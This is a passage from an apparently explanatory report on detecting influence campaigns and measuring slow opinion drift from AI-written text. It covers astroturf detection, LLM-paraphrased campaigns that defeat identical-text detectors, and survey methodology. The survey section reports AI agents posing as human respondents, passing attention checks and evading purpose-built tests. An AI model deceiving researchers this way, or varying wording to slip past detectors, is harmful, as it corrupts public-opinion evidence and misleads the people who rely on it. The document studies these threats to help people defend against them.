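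When astroturfing is rare, even a rule with a 1% false-alarm rate can flag mostly innocent accounts. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's million accounts are astroturfers. A rule that catches 80% of them and flags 1% of everyone else will correctly flag 800 accounts and wrongly flag 9,990, so about 93% of flagged accounts will be innocent.

The 74% also applies only to campaigns somebody had already caught. Schoch and colleagues acknowledge that Twitter may have found the accounts with similar techniques, which would mean their method was bound to do well. They included the South Korean accounts partly to guard against this, because those account names came from agents' computers. Nobody knows how the rule would perform on campaigns Twitter never noticed.

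Detection does worse in newer tests that include ordinary users for comparison. Silva and colleagues ranked accounts from nine campaigns by how suspicious they looked, and measured success with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. Their best version averaged about 0.75, but results varied widely. It scored 1.0 on a Venezuelan campaign and 0.97 on the Cuban one, but only 0.34 on one of the Iranian campaigns, where ordinary users looked more coordinated than the campaign's own accounts.

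Without a comparison group, researchers can see coordination where none exists. Wang and colleagues had reported signs that 13 states were coordinating their influence campaigns. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, checked this by comparing the states' accounts with ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. In 197 comparisons, they found no pair of states whose accounts were significantly more alike, or more involved with each other, than the ordinary users were.

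### Fans and activists

Working together online is normal. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, says it helps online communities and social movements work. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that people can also act in similar ways at the same time without an organiser, for instance when a meme or a hashtag spreads.

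Fans of Korean pop music are the best-known false positives. In February 2020, YouTube removed millions of views from a new video by the group BTS as a precaution against bots. According to Post45's *Bots and Binaries* (2023), this hindered real fans who were trying to break the record for views in 24 hours. Graphika's *Don't Blame It on the Bots* reports that such fans posted over 6 billion tweets in 2019 and used the same habits to organise during the Black Lives Matter protests. The example is a good one, though Graphika sells analysis of online communities and so has a commercial interest in arguing that counting bots isn't enough.

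Protesters are harder to classify. *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media* (2021) describes three suspicious users who promoted protests with the same hashtags at very similar times, each focusing on a different American state. They might have been covert operatives or three committed volunteers who divided up the work. The paper calls for caution in using tools that detect coordination.

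The same problem would arise with parental tracking. If a children's charity asked its members to post a set text against secret tracking, hundreds of parents might post the same words within an hour. A platform that removed all these posts would silence one side of the argument and could itself shift what other parents thought was normal.

### When AI varies the wording

Identical text gave away the South Korean agents, but language models can easily word the same message in many different ways. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how this affects detection. They collected just over a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels. About a fifth of the messages concerned Israel's conflicts with Gaza and Iran. They then had a language model write campaigns about invented organisations and vague rumours, and added these to the data without posting anything on Telegram.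 Each fake channel contained mostly ordinary posts, with the campaign's message mixed in.

A detector that looked for identical text found copied messages perfectly, but when each channel used its own wording, the detector's AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. A detector that compared meaning separated campaign channels from real ones almost perfectly when a campaign pushed its message often, even if half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

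Quieter campaigns were harder to find. The meaning-based detector still had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94, but many real channels resembled each other more than the campaign's channels did. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign.

When the detector was set to catch 80% of the channels in the hardest of these campaigns, it also flagged 16.6% of real channels. It wrongly flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, 16% of pro-Russian channels and 2% of Palestinian or Arab channels, though some of these groups were small. Channels that relay the same news agencies naturally look alike, so a platform that relied on such a detector would punish some political communities more than others.

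Ambient stories should be even harder to detect. Every campaign in this test repeated some claim, so the detector could look for text with similar meaning. Two ambient stories may share only a small detail, such as a father glancing at his phone. If one is about a quarrel and the other about a lost dog, software that compares whole stories will mostly pick up the different plots, not the shared detail.

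Combining several signals also doesn't settle who wrote the text. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) scores sources on four signals, including repeated phrases and bursts of posting, but deliberately makes no claim about whether AI wrote any message. One Russian channel ranked first for similarity of meaning but last overall, so relying on any single signal would have been misleading.

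### When everyone uses the same model

In the other half of the *TeleTwin* study, which bears directly on default drift, Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulation of Telegram in which one language model played 100 channels, each based on a real one. When they added campaigns to the simulation, every detector failed. The meaning-based detector scored about 0.6 on the kind of campaign it had easily found in the real data.

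The main reason was that the simulated channels were already so alike, because they all used the same model to react to the same news. The typical simulated channel scored about 40 times as high on the detector's coordination scale as the typical real one, even though none of the simulated channels was part of a campaign.

Real AI-written text is far less uniform than the text in the simulation. Dolezal and colleagues found that two random AI-written web pages have almost nothing in common, and real authors use several models for many different purposes. The simulation is better read as a warning about narrow subjects, such as bedtime stories about families, where one or two models might supply much of the text. As the number of honest authors using those models grew, an investigator would find it harder to tell a campaign's text from ordinary writing.

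In the simulation, the detector also flagged many of the ordinary channels that had seen the campaign's claims and repeated them in their own posts. This is a problem for anyone studying whether a campaign has worked, because if a hidden operator changed what parents thought about tracking, the parents it persuaded could look like its accomplices.

### What could still reveal an ambient campaign

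The most conclusive evidence about past campaigns came from documents. Prosecutors had the South Korean agents' emails, and an anonymous blogger leaked those of the Chinese propaganda office. Campaigns need staff, contracts and money, however varied their text is. Ownership and payment records can therefore connect publishers whose stories have nothing obvious in common, much as He and Govindan connected 18 websites through a single advertising account. A common owner isn't proof of a campaign, since many honest companies publish under several names, but investigators can use it to decide which stories to read together.

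Comparing themes across publishers could help researchers choose which ones to investigate. They would count how often each publisher's family stories show casual tracking, as Gerbner's coders counted violence, and compare the result with a baseline. Suppose such scenes appear in 10% of family stories overall but in 12 of one publisher's 40. Chance alone would produce a count that high in about one in 2,600 publishers, so the stories deserve a closer look, though a check of several thousand publishers would turn up one or two by luck. The count might also be high because the publisher specialises in stories about anxious parents.

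The baseline determines what such a comparison can reveal. Comparing with older stories by human authors would show whether AI-written fiction as a whole has moved. Comparing with stories the same models write without steering would show whether a publisher has gone beyond the default. The second comparison would not flag an operator whose stories matched the default exactly, even though that operator would be publishing more of them.

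Measuring a lean in a model's text takes far fewer resources than measuring its effect on readers, which could require thousands of families. A researcher can ask two models for 1,000 family stories each, without mentioning tracking, and count the stories in which tracking looks routine. If the shares are 8% and 12%, the gap is about three times its standard error and unlikely to be chance. Repeating the audit after each update would show when a lean appeared but not why, because a sudden change might come from a developer's deliberate choice, planted training text or an accident, as with the lighthouse keepers.

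Provenance labels record what tool produced a piece of content. Readers could use them to learn that a story came from a particular model, and auditors could use them to sort stories by model. But the labels wouldn't show who had paid for a story, and readers couldn't conclude anything from a missing label.

Many of these checks depend on data that only platforms hold, such as the internet addresses from which people log in. Schoch and colleagues could study so many campaigns because Twitter had published its data on them. Silva and colleagues write that most platforms now lack transparency, which makes information on campaigns extremely hard to get, and Telegram publishes no data on the accounts it removes. Keller and colleagues add that when a platform permanently deletes a campaign's accounts, nobody can re-examine them if better evidence emerges. Wider access would also have a drawback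 in this case, because research into attitudes to monitoring would itself involve monitoring what parents write.

### Default drift has no conspirators

Suppose a model gives ten thousand writers the same character, a father who keeps checking his phone. The writers have no link to one another, nobody pays or instructs them, and they publish at different times. A network analysis of their accounts should therefore find no coordination. The stories can still influence readers, because they are as slanted as they would be if a government ministry had ordered them.

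Software that compares the meaning of the stories could make the opposite mistake and flag the writers as a network, when all they have in common is a product that millions of other people also use. Removing their accounts would be unjust and would achieve little, because the model would keep putting the same father in other people's stories.

The principal–agent argument also fails here. It predicts that astroturfing will leave traces because hired workers don't share their manager's goals and do the minimum. A novelist who likes a scene a model suggested is pursuing her own goals rather than doing the minimum for a manager, and she may revise the scene until it doesn't resemble anyone else's.

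Some cases fall in between. If a state planted text that ended up in a model's training data, the conspirators would be several steps removed from the authors named on the stories, and investigators who studied only those authors would never find them. Investigators would have to examine the training data, which for most leading models only the developer can see.

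## How to measure slow change in a whole population

To detect drift, researchers have to show that a population's average answer to a survey question has moved by more than chance would explain, which mostly takes time and thousands of respondents. Tracing slanted stories to their sources doesn't show whether readers changed their minds. To attribute the drift to AI-written text, researchers also have to compare people who read different amounts of it, or who started reading it at different times. This gets harder every year because it requires people who have read little AI-written text, and they may soon be hard to find.

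### Repeated surveys and panels

Researchers can ask the same question of a new random sample each time (a repeated cross-section) or of the same people each time (a panel). Cross-sections include adults who have just turned 18 but can't show which individuals changed. Panels can, but members drop out, and answering the same questions every year may lead people to form opinions they wouldn't otherwise have had.

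Repeated surveys can pick up slow drift. Researchers started the New Hampshire surveys described in *Tracking Public Beliefs About Anthropogenic Climate Change* to watch for changes in opinion. At first they were surprised by how little changed. But between 2010 and 2015, the share of residents who accepted that people are changing the climate rose from 53% to 58%, or about a point a year.

An average can also move without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 90% of adults remain in the population for the next several years, and half of them approve of parental tracking throughout. The other 10% die, and 40% of them had approved. Of the young adults who replace them, 70% approve. Overall approval rises from 49% to 52%. Demographers call this cohort replacement (a cohort is the people born in the same period). In *Where does social change come from?*, Firebaugh showed how to separate its effect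 from individual change using only repeated cross-sections.

Researchers would ideally distinguish the effects of getting older, of events that affect everyone at once, and of growing up at a particular time. No survey can do this without extra assumptions, because a person's age and the current year together give the year of birth. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, settle for a simpler split. They predict people's answers from their birth cohort alone, then let each cohort's average also rise or fall steadily over time:

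τ = variation explained by cohort alone / variation explained when cohorts can also change

A value near 1 means that generational replacement accounts for the trend, and a value near 0 means that all generations changed together. Across 56 questions in eight countries, replacement mattered more for subjects that people find hard to discuss. Parents discuss phones fairly freely, so opinions of tracking may be more likely to change within generations, though this is a guess.

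Even a trend that came entirely from replacement could be due to AI. If AI-written bedtime stories gave children a more relaxed view of tracking, and they still held it at 18, the adult average would shift without any adult changing their mind.

### How rarely adults change for good

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested whether adults' attitudes change lastingly or only fluctuate around a settled position. They used 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed panels of Americans three times over four years. For each question, they predicted the third answer from the other two:

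third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β measures how consistent people are. If changes last, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does, and φ should approach 1. If people's answers only fluctuate, the first two predict the third equally well and φ is 0.5. Most estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If these changes had all been temporary or mistakes, about 129 of them should have given the new answer again in the third interview. 147 did, so only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have made a lasting change. Most questions had similarly low rates, and about 40% had no sign of lasting change. Gay rights was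 an exception, probably because politicians and the public were arguing about it so much at the time. On some other questions, lasting change was concentrated among people aged 30 or under.

Four years is a short time to look for slow change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used six longer panels and found lasting change on most questions. The change was small, averaging about 0.07 SD in ten years according to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues. They also examined 609 questions from five countries and again found that change was common but usually small. If AI-written stories shifted attitudes to tracking by 0.05 SD in five years, that would be fairly fast by comparison.

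Kiley and Vaisey's result is less of a problem for the drift argument than it first appears, because it can't rule out a slight movement of everyone in the same direction. If every American became slightly more relaxed about tracking, people's positions relative to one another would stay the same. The whole shift would go into the constant α, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge, and φ would not change. Their study is good evidence that few adults change their minds while others stay put, but researchers would have to look for a shared shift in the averages.

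### How many people a small change requires

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two separate samples, the number of people needed in each is:

*n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*²

Here *d* is the change measured in standard deviations, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (for the 5% risk) and 0.84 (for the 80% chance). In a panel, researchers compare each person's answers with that person's earlier ones, so they can multiply *n* by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the earlier and later answers.

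| Change to detect | Design | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 SD | Two separate samples | 1,000 in each |
| 0.05 SD | Two separate samples | 6,270 in each |
| 0.05 SD | One panel, *r* = 0.7 | 1,880 |
| From 50% to 52% | Two separate samples | 9,800 in each |
| 0.01 SD | Two separate samples | 156,800 in each |

An ordinary poll of 1,000 people is therefore far too small. Yes-or-no questions need larger samples than ratings because they don't record how strongly people approve. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.05 SD moves an even split to about 52%, so the table's figures of 6,270 for ratings and 9,800 for yes-or-no answers are for the same change in opinion. Pollsters who ask for a rating from 0 to 100 could need about a third fewer interviews.

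These are minimums, because real samples need weighting to match the population, which makes estimates less precise, and because panels lose members. If 10% of members left each year, researchers would have to recruit about 3,200 people to have 1,880 after five years.

Spreading 10,000 interviews over ten annual surveys instead of two makes a small change harder to detect, but it lets researchers distinguish a gradual drift from a single jump after a scandal. Two surveys of 5,000 people could detect a total change of about 0.056 SD. Ten annual surveys of 1,000 could detect a steady drift of about 0.01 SD a year, which adds up to 0.09 SD between the first and the last.

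### Keeping the questions and the method fixed

Small changes in method can easily move an average by more than 0.05 SD. Parents may react differently to "tracking" a child and "checking where she is", and may give an interviewer a more respectable answer than they would type into a website. A pollster who switched from telephone to web halfway through a study could mistake the difference for drift. It is safest to keep the wording and the survey method the same throughout. If a switch is unavoidable, the pollster can run both methods for a year, assign people to them at random, and measure how much the results differ.

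Consistent survey methods can make slow change easier to detect. *Generation gaps in US public opinion on renewable energy and climate change* reports 13 New Hampshire surveys from 2012 to 2018 in which results changed little from one survey to the next, while support for renewable energy gradually rose by about 21 points. The paper attributes this steadiness partly to consistent sampling and interviewing.

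A change in software, like a change in a questionnaire, can be mistaken for a change in the population. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, noticed that "um" suddenly became more common in YouTube's transcripts around May 2020. They thought a change in YouTube's transcription software was a more likely cause than people hesitating more, so for their main study they transcribed all the audio themselves with one model.

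A question can also change meaning while its wording stays the same. Confidence in the executive branch had the highest φ of all Kiley and Vaisey's questions, but the evidence of lasting change came almost entirely from the panel that spanned a change of president, when the question came to refer to a different administration. "A tracking app" may mean something different in 2031, perhaps an app that also listens. Asking about a parent who "can see on a map where her child is" would be less likely to change meaning.

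### When machines answer the survey

Online surveys may be becoming an unreliable way to measure attitudes. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that takes surveys while posing as a person. It keeps to an assigned age, income and home state, remembers its earlier answers and makes typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. In polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 people, 10 to 52 AI respondents could have changed which candidate was ahead.

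Contamination of survey samples by AI agents is especially dangerous for studies of slow change because it can grow from year to year. Suppose AI agents rate parental tracking half a standard deviation more favourably than people do. If their share of the sample rises from zero to 10%, the average rises by 0.05 standard deviations even though no parent has changed their mind. This error could easily be in the same direction as the drift researchers are looking for, since similar models may be writing the stories and filling in the questionnaires.

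A researcher who surveyed people in person one year and on MTurk the next could mistake the difference between the two samples for a large shift in attitudes to AI. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) used in-person trials with 211 people to choose five tests that few people fail. Only 2.4% of those people failed any of the tests, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on MTurk, the lowest and highest rates among seven online platforms. When asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys, MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 in person. After the researchers removed suspicious responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

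Researchers disagree about how common AI-generated responses are in online surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing a questionnaire is much easier than keeping a fake account alive on a platform that checks identities and devices over time. The distinction is fair, though one of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that concluded chatbots were not yet doing so, though some of its authors also had ties to Prolific. Zhang and colleagues found large differences between platforms, which suggests that the rate depends on where researchers recruit participants.

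Cost deters people who fake survey responses for the payment, but not an operator determined to fake a trend. The only agent that Zhang and colleagues never caught was designed with full knowledge of their tests and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. An operator could buy 50 such responses for about $310, if it could also get the accounts into the sample. Real parents who saw a published poll that exaggerated approval of tracking would then be misinformed about what others think.

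Identity checks don't stop real people from consulting a chatbot. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question, though some may not have been using AI. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that AI-influenced data can look human while carrying a model's distortions. If a mother asks a chatbot whether tracking is acceptable and then ticks a box, the survey may record the chatbot's answer as her own attitude.

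Westwood thinks that surveys which recruit from random lists of home addresses are probably immune to fake respondents. Interviewing part of the sample in person each year would also guard against chatbots. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that he also calls for technology to verify that respondents are real people. But people who dislike monitoring may refuse to prove who they are, and the survey would then understate opposition to monitoring.

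### Linking a change to what people read

Brazilian television reached different towns in different years, so researchers could compare towns that had it with towns that did not yet. Products that contain AI-written text also arrive in different places at different times. Suppose an app for family stories launches in Danish in 2027 and in Finnish in 2029. If approval of tracking rises by 0.05 SD in Denmark and 0.02 SD in Finland between the two launches, researchers can attribute the 0.03 SD difference to the app, assuming that opinion in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

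The comparison stops working once Finland has the app too. If the stories add 0.01 SD a year in each country from the day they arrive, both countries will rise by 0.01 SD in 2030, and the difference between the two changes will be zero. Influence between countries causes a similar error. If Finns hear that Danish parents have become more relaxed and follow their example, Finland's change will include part of the app's effect, and researchers will subtract that part by mistake.

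Randomly assigning what people read gives better evidence. Researchers could run a reading app or a social media feed and show casual tracking scenes to half of its users. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, but the other half will still come across such scenes elsewhere. If everyone already sees 150 a year and the app adds another 150, the experiment measures the effect of going from 150 to 300. If the first 150 caused most of the change in attitudes, the result could be close to zero even though the scenes had changed attitudes across the whole country.

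Conversation also narrows the gap between treated and untreated people. If the scenes move treated parents by 0.05 SD, and those parents move their untreated friends by 0.02 SD, the measured difference is only 0.03 SD. The eight-week chatbot experiment assigned individuals, so it could have missed this kind of influence. Assigning whole schools would keep most of the conversations within one group, but the sample would have to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of families per school and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between schools. With 40 families per school and a ρ of 0.01, the factor is 1.39.

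Researchers can also log what people read and check whether those who read more tracking scenes changed more. This works even if everyone has read some, as long as the amount varies enough to compare. A log misses what a parent picks up from a neighbour who read the stories. The more basic weakness is that people choose what they read, so something else, such as a child's first phone, could cause both the reading and the change in attitude. A panel can show which came first, but it can't rule out a shared cause.

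### Measures beyond opinion questions

People's beliefs about what others do and approve of could shift before their own attitudes do, so surveys should measure both. Researchers can ask people to estimate how many parents out of 100 track a teenager and how many approve of it, then compare the estimates with what parents report about themselves. A small bonus for a close estimate would give people a reason to think about parents they know instead of giving the first number that comes to mind.

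Vignettes are short descriptions whose details vary at random. In a vignette about a parent who tracks a daughter with an app, for example, the daughter could be 15 or 25 and might or might not know about the app. Two versions of each of Nissenbaum's five parameters give 32 possible descriptions, and each person rates a few of them. Repeating this every year would show whether people had become more relaxed about parents tracking their children in general or only about parents who do it openly.

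Choices that involve real money are harder to distort. Researchers could offer to pay parents who track their child with an app to switch it off for a week, with the child's agreement, and record the lowest amount each parent accepts. If the average amount rose over time, parents would be more attached to tracking, though perhaps only because the app had improved.

Some measures don't depend on what people are willing to admit. The Implicit Association Test times how quickly people sort words and pictures. For example, if someone sorts faster when thin people and good words share a key than when fat people and good words do, the test records an automatic preference for thin people. Charlesworth and Banaji's *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (2022) used more than 7.1 million tests, taken by volunteers on a public website, to track such attitudes from 2007 to 2020. Implicit bias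 fell by 65% for sexuality and 26% for race, but hardly changed for age, disability or body weight. Trends up to 2016 predicted the next four years well.

In *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026) added 2.5 million respondents from 2021 to 2024 and found that, contrary to the forecasts, the earlier declines in bias had stalled or reversed. Bias increased most on sexuality, transgender people, race and skin tone, and it grew more among younger people than older people. ChatGPT came out in the middle of this period. Researchers who projected the old trends forward and attributed any departure to AI would have concluded that AI had a large effect, but Charlesworth and colleagues think political events and rhetoric are a likelier explanation. Extrapolating from a long, steady trend is therefore a poor substitute for a comparison group.

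### What the spread of "delve" shows

Changes in vocabulary are the clearest evidence so far that AI-written text can alter people's habits even when it contains no argument. Yakura and colleagues had GPT models edit human-written texts and noted which words the models added most often. "Delve" was at or near the top. They looked for these words in 824,634 podcast episodes, keeping only conversations that sounded unscripted, to rule out speakers reading ChatGPT's text aloud.

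Nearly everyone could use ChatGPT from the same day, so the researchers compared words instead of people. For each word that ChatGPT favoured, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of words that ChatGPT neither favoured nor avoided, weighted to match the favoured word's use before the release. From 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than expected from its control (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the test with false, earlier release dates. They accept that ChatGPT might have affected the comparison words too.

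In one experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of other tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), a smaller study, is less conclusive. It compared 22.1 million words of conversation from science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Words associated with AI became moderately more common overall, while their synonyms hardly changed. But only five of the 20 AI-associated words rose significantly, and two fell significantly. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the shift or sped up a change already under way.

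Together, these studies make it likely that people absorb some features of AI-written text without noticing, but they don't show a change in attitudes. People can start saying "delve" instead of "explore" without changing their minds about anything, and they have no convictions about the word that might make them resist it. The trend was also neither slow nor permanent. By early 2026, "delve" had fallen to 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts. People had learned to associate it with AI, and newer models used it less. "Boast" and "meticulous" kept their gains, perhaps because fewer people knew they were typical of AI.

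Words that imply a judgement would be more informative. If parents who used to say "spying" began to say "checking in", their attitudes to monitoring their children might have softened too. Researchers could measure such shifts with word embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers based on the words around it. They could build a separate embedding for each year of a parents' forum and check whether "tracking" was moving closer to "care" and further from "control". But if AI wrote some of the posts, the embeddings would mix the models' associations with the parents' own. Recorded conversation is safer, though researchers would still need to survey the same speakers, because a mother can start saying "checking in" and still hate monitoring her child.

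### A five-year study of location checking

A study of the father who checks his phone could combine these methods, starting with a content index. Every three months, researchers would audit 1,000 family stories from the leading models and 1,000 recently published ones. Human coders would take the share of stories in which a parent's tracking looks routine and subtract the share in which somebody objects to it. If the index stayed near zero, there would be little case for drift in this norm, and researchers would know that before surveying any parents.

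The panel would start with 3,200 adults, recruited by post from random addresses, with some of the interviews in person. Each year they would rate a few vignettes and answer the same questions about their own attitudes and about what they think other parents do and approve of. Fresh samples of 2,000 in the first and last years would include new adults and show whether taking part had changed the panel.

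About a third of the panel might agree to an app that logs what they read. Researchers would use the logs mainly to estimate how many tracking scenes an ordinary reader meets in a year. People willing to let researchers monitor their reading are probably more relaxed about monitoring in general, so the volunteers would be a biased sample. Everyone in the panel answers the same questions, so the researchers could measure this bias, and they should adjust for it before treating the volunteers' reading as typical.

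In the randomised part, 333 schools would offer families a free story app for three years. In 111 schools, every family's stories would include casual tracking scenes, at three times the rate found in the logs. In another 111, no family's stories would include them. In the remaining 111, half of the families, chosen at random, would get the scenes. Comparing the other half with families in the schools where nobody got the scenes would show how far the effect spreads through conversation. Parents would know that the study concerned stories and family life, but would not learn until the end which detail varied.

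With 40 families in each school, each group would have 4,440 families. A single survey would need 6,270 families per group to detect a gap of 0.05 standard deviations. Adjusting for families' earlier answers would cut that to about 3,200 if those answers correlate at 0.7 with later ones. Families in the same school tend to be similar, which raises the requirement to about 4,450.

The researchers would also ask about norms that the stories should not affect, such as whether a parent may read a teenager's paper diary or a landlord may enter without notice. They would have to check in the content index that AI-written stories rarely show either. These questions would serve the same purpose as the comparison words in the study of "delve". They would help to reveal a general change in attitudes to privacy, as would a question about employers who track their staff. The comparison would be imperfect,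 because stories that made parents more relaxed about tracking might also make them more relaxed about reading diaries.

Before the first story went out, the researchers would publish the result that would count against drift. They would compare schools where every family got the scenes with schools where none did. A reasonable choice is a 95% confidence interval for the gap that lies entirely below 0.05 SD after three years. If the scenes had no effect, the study would have about an 80% chance of producing that result. Proponents of drift would have to agree in advance that three years at triple the normal dose was a fair test. They could still believe in a smaller effect. To rule out 0.01 SD with the same confidence, the study would need 25 times as many families, or about 333,000.
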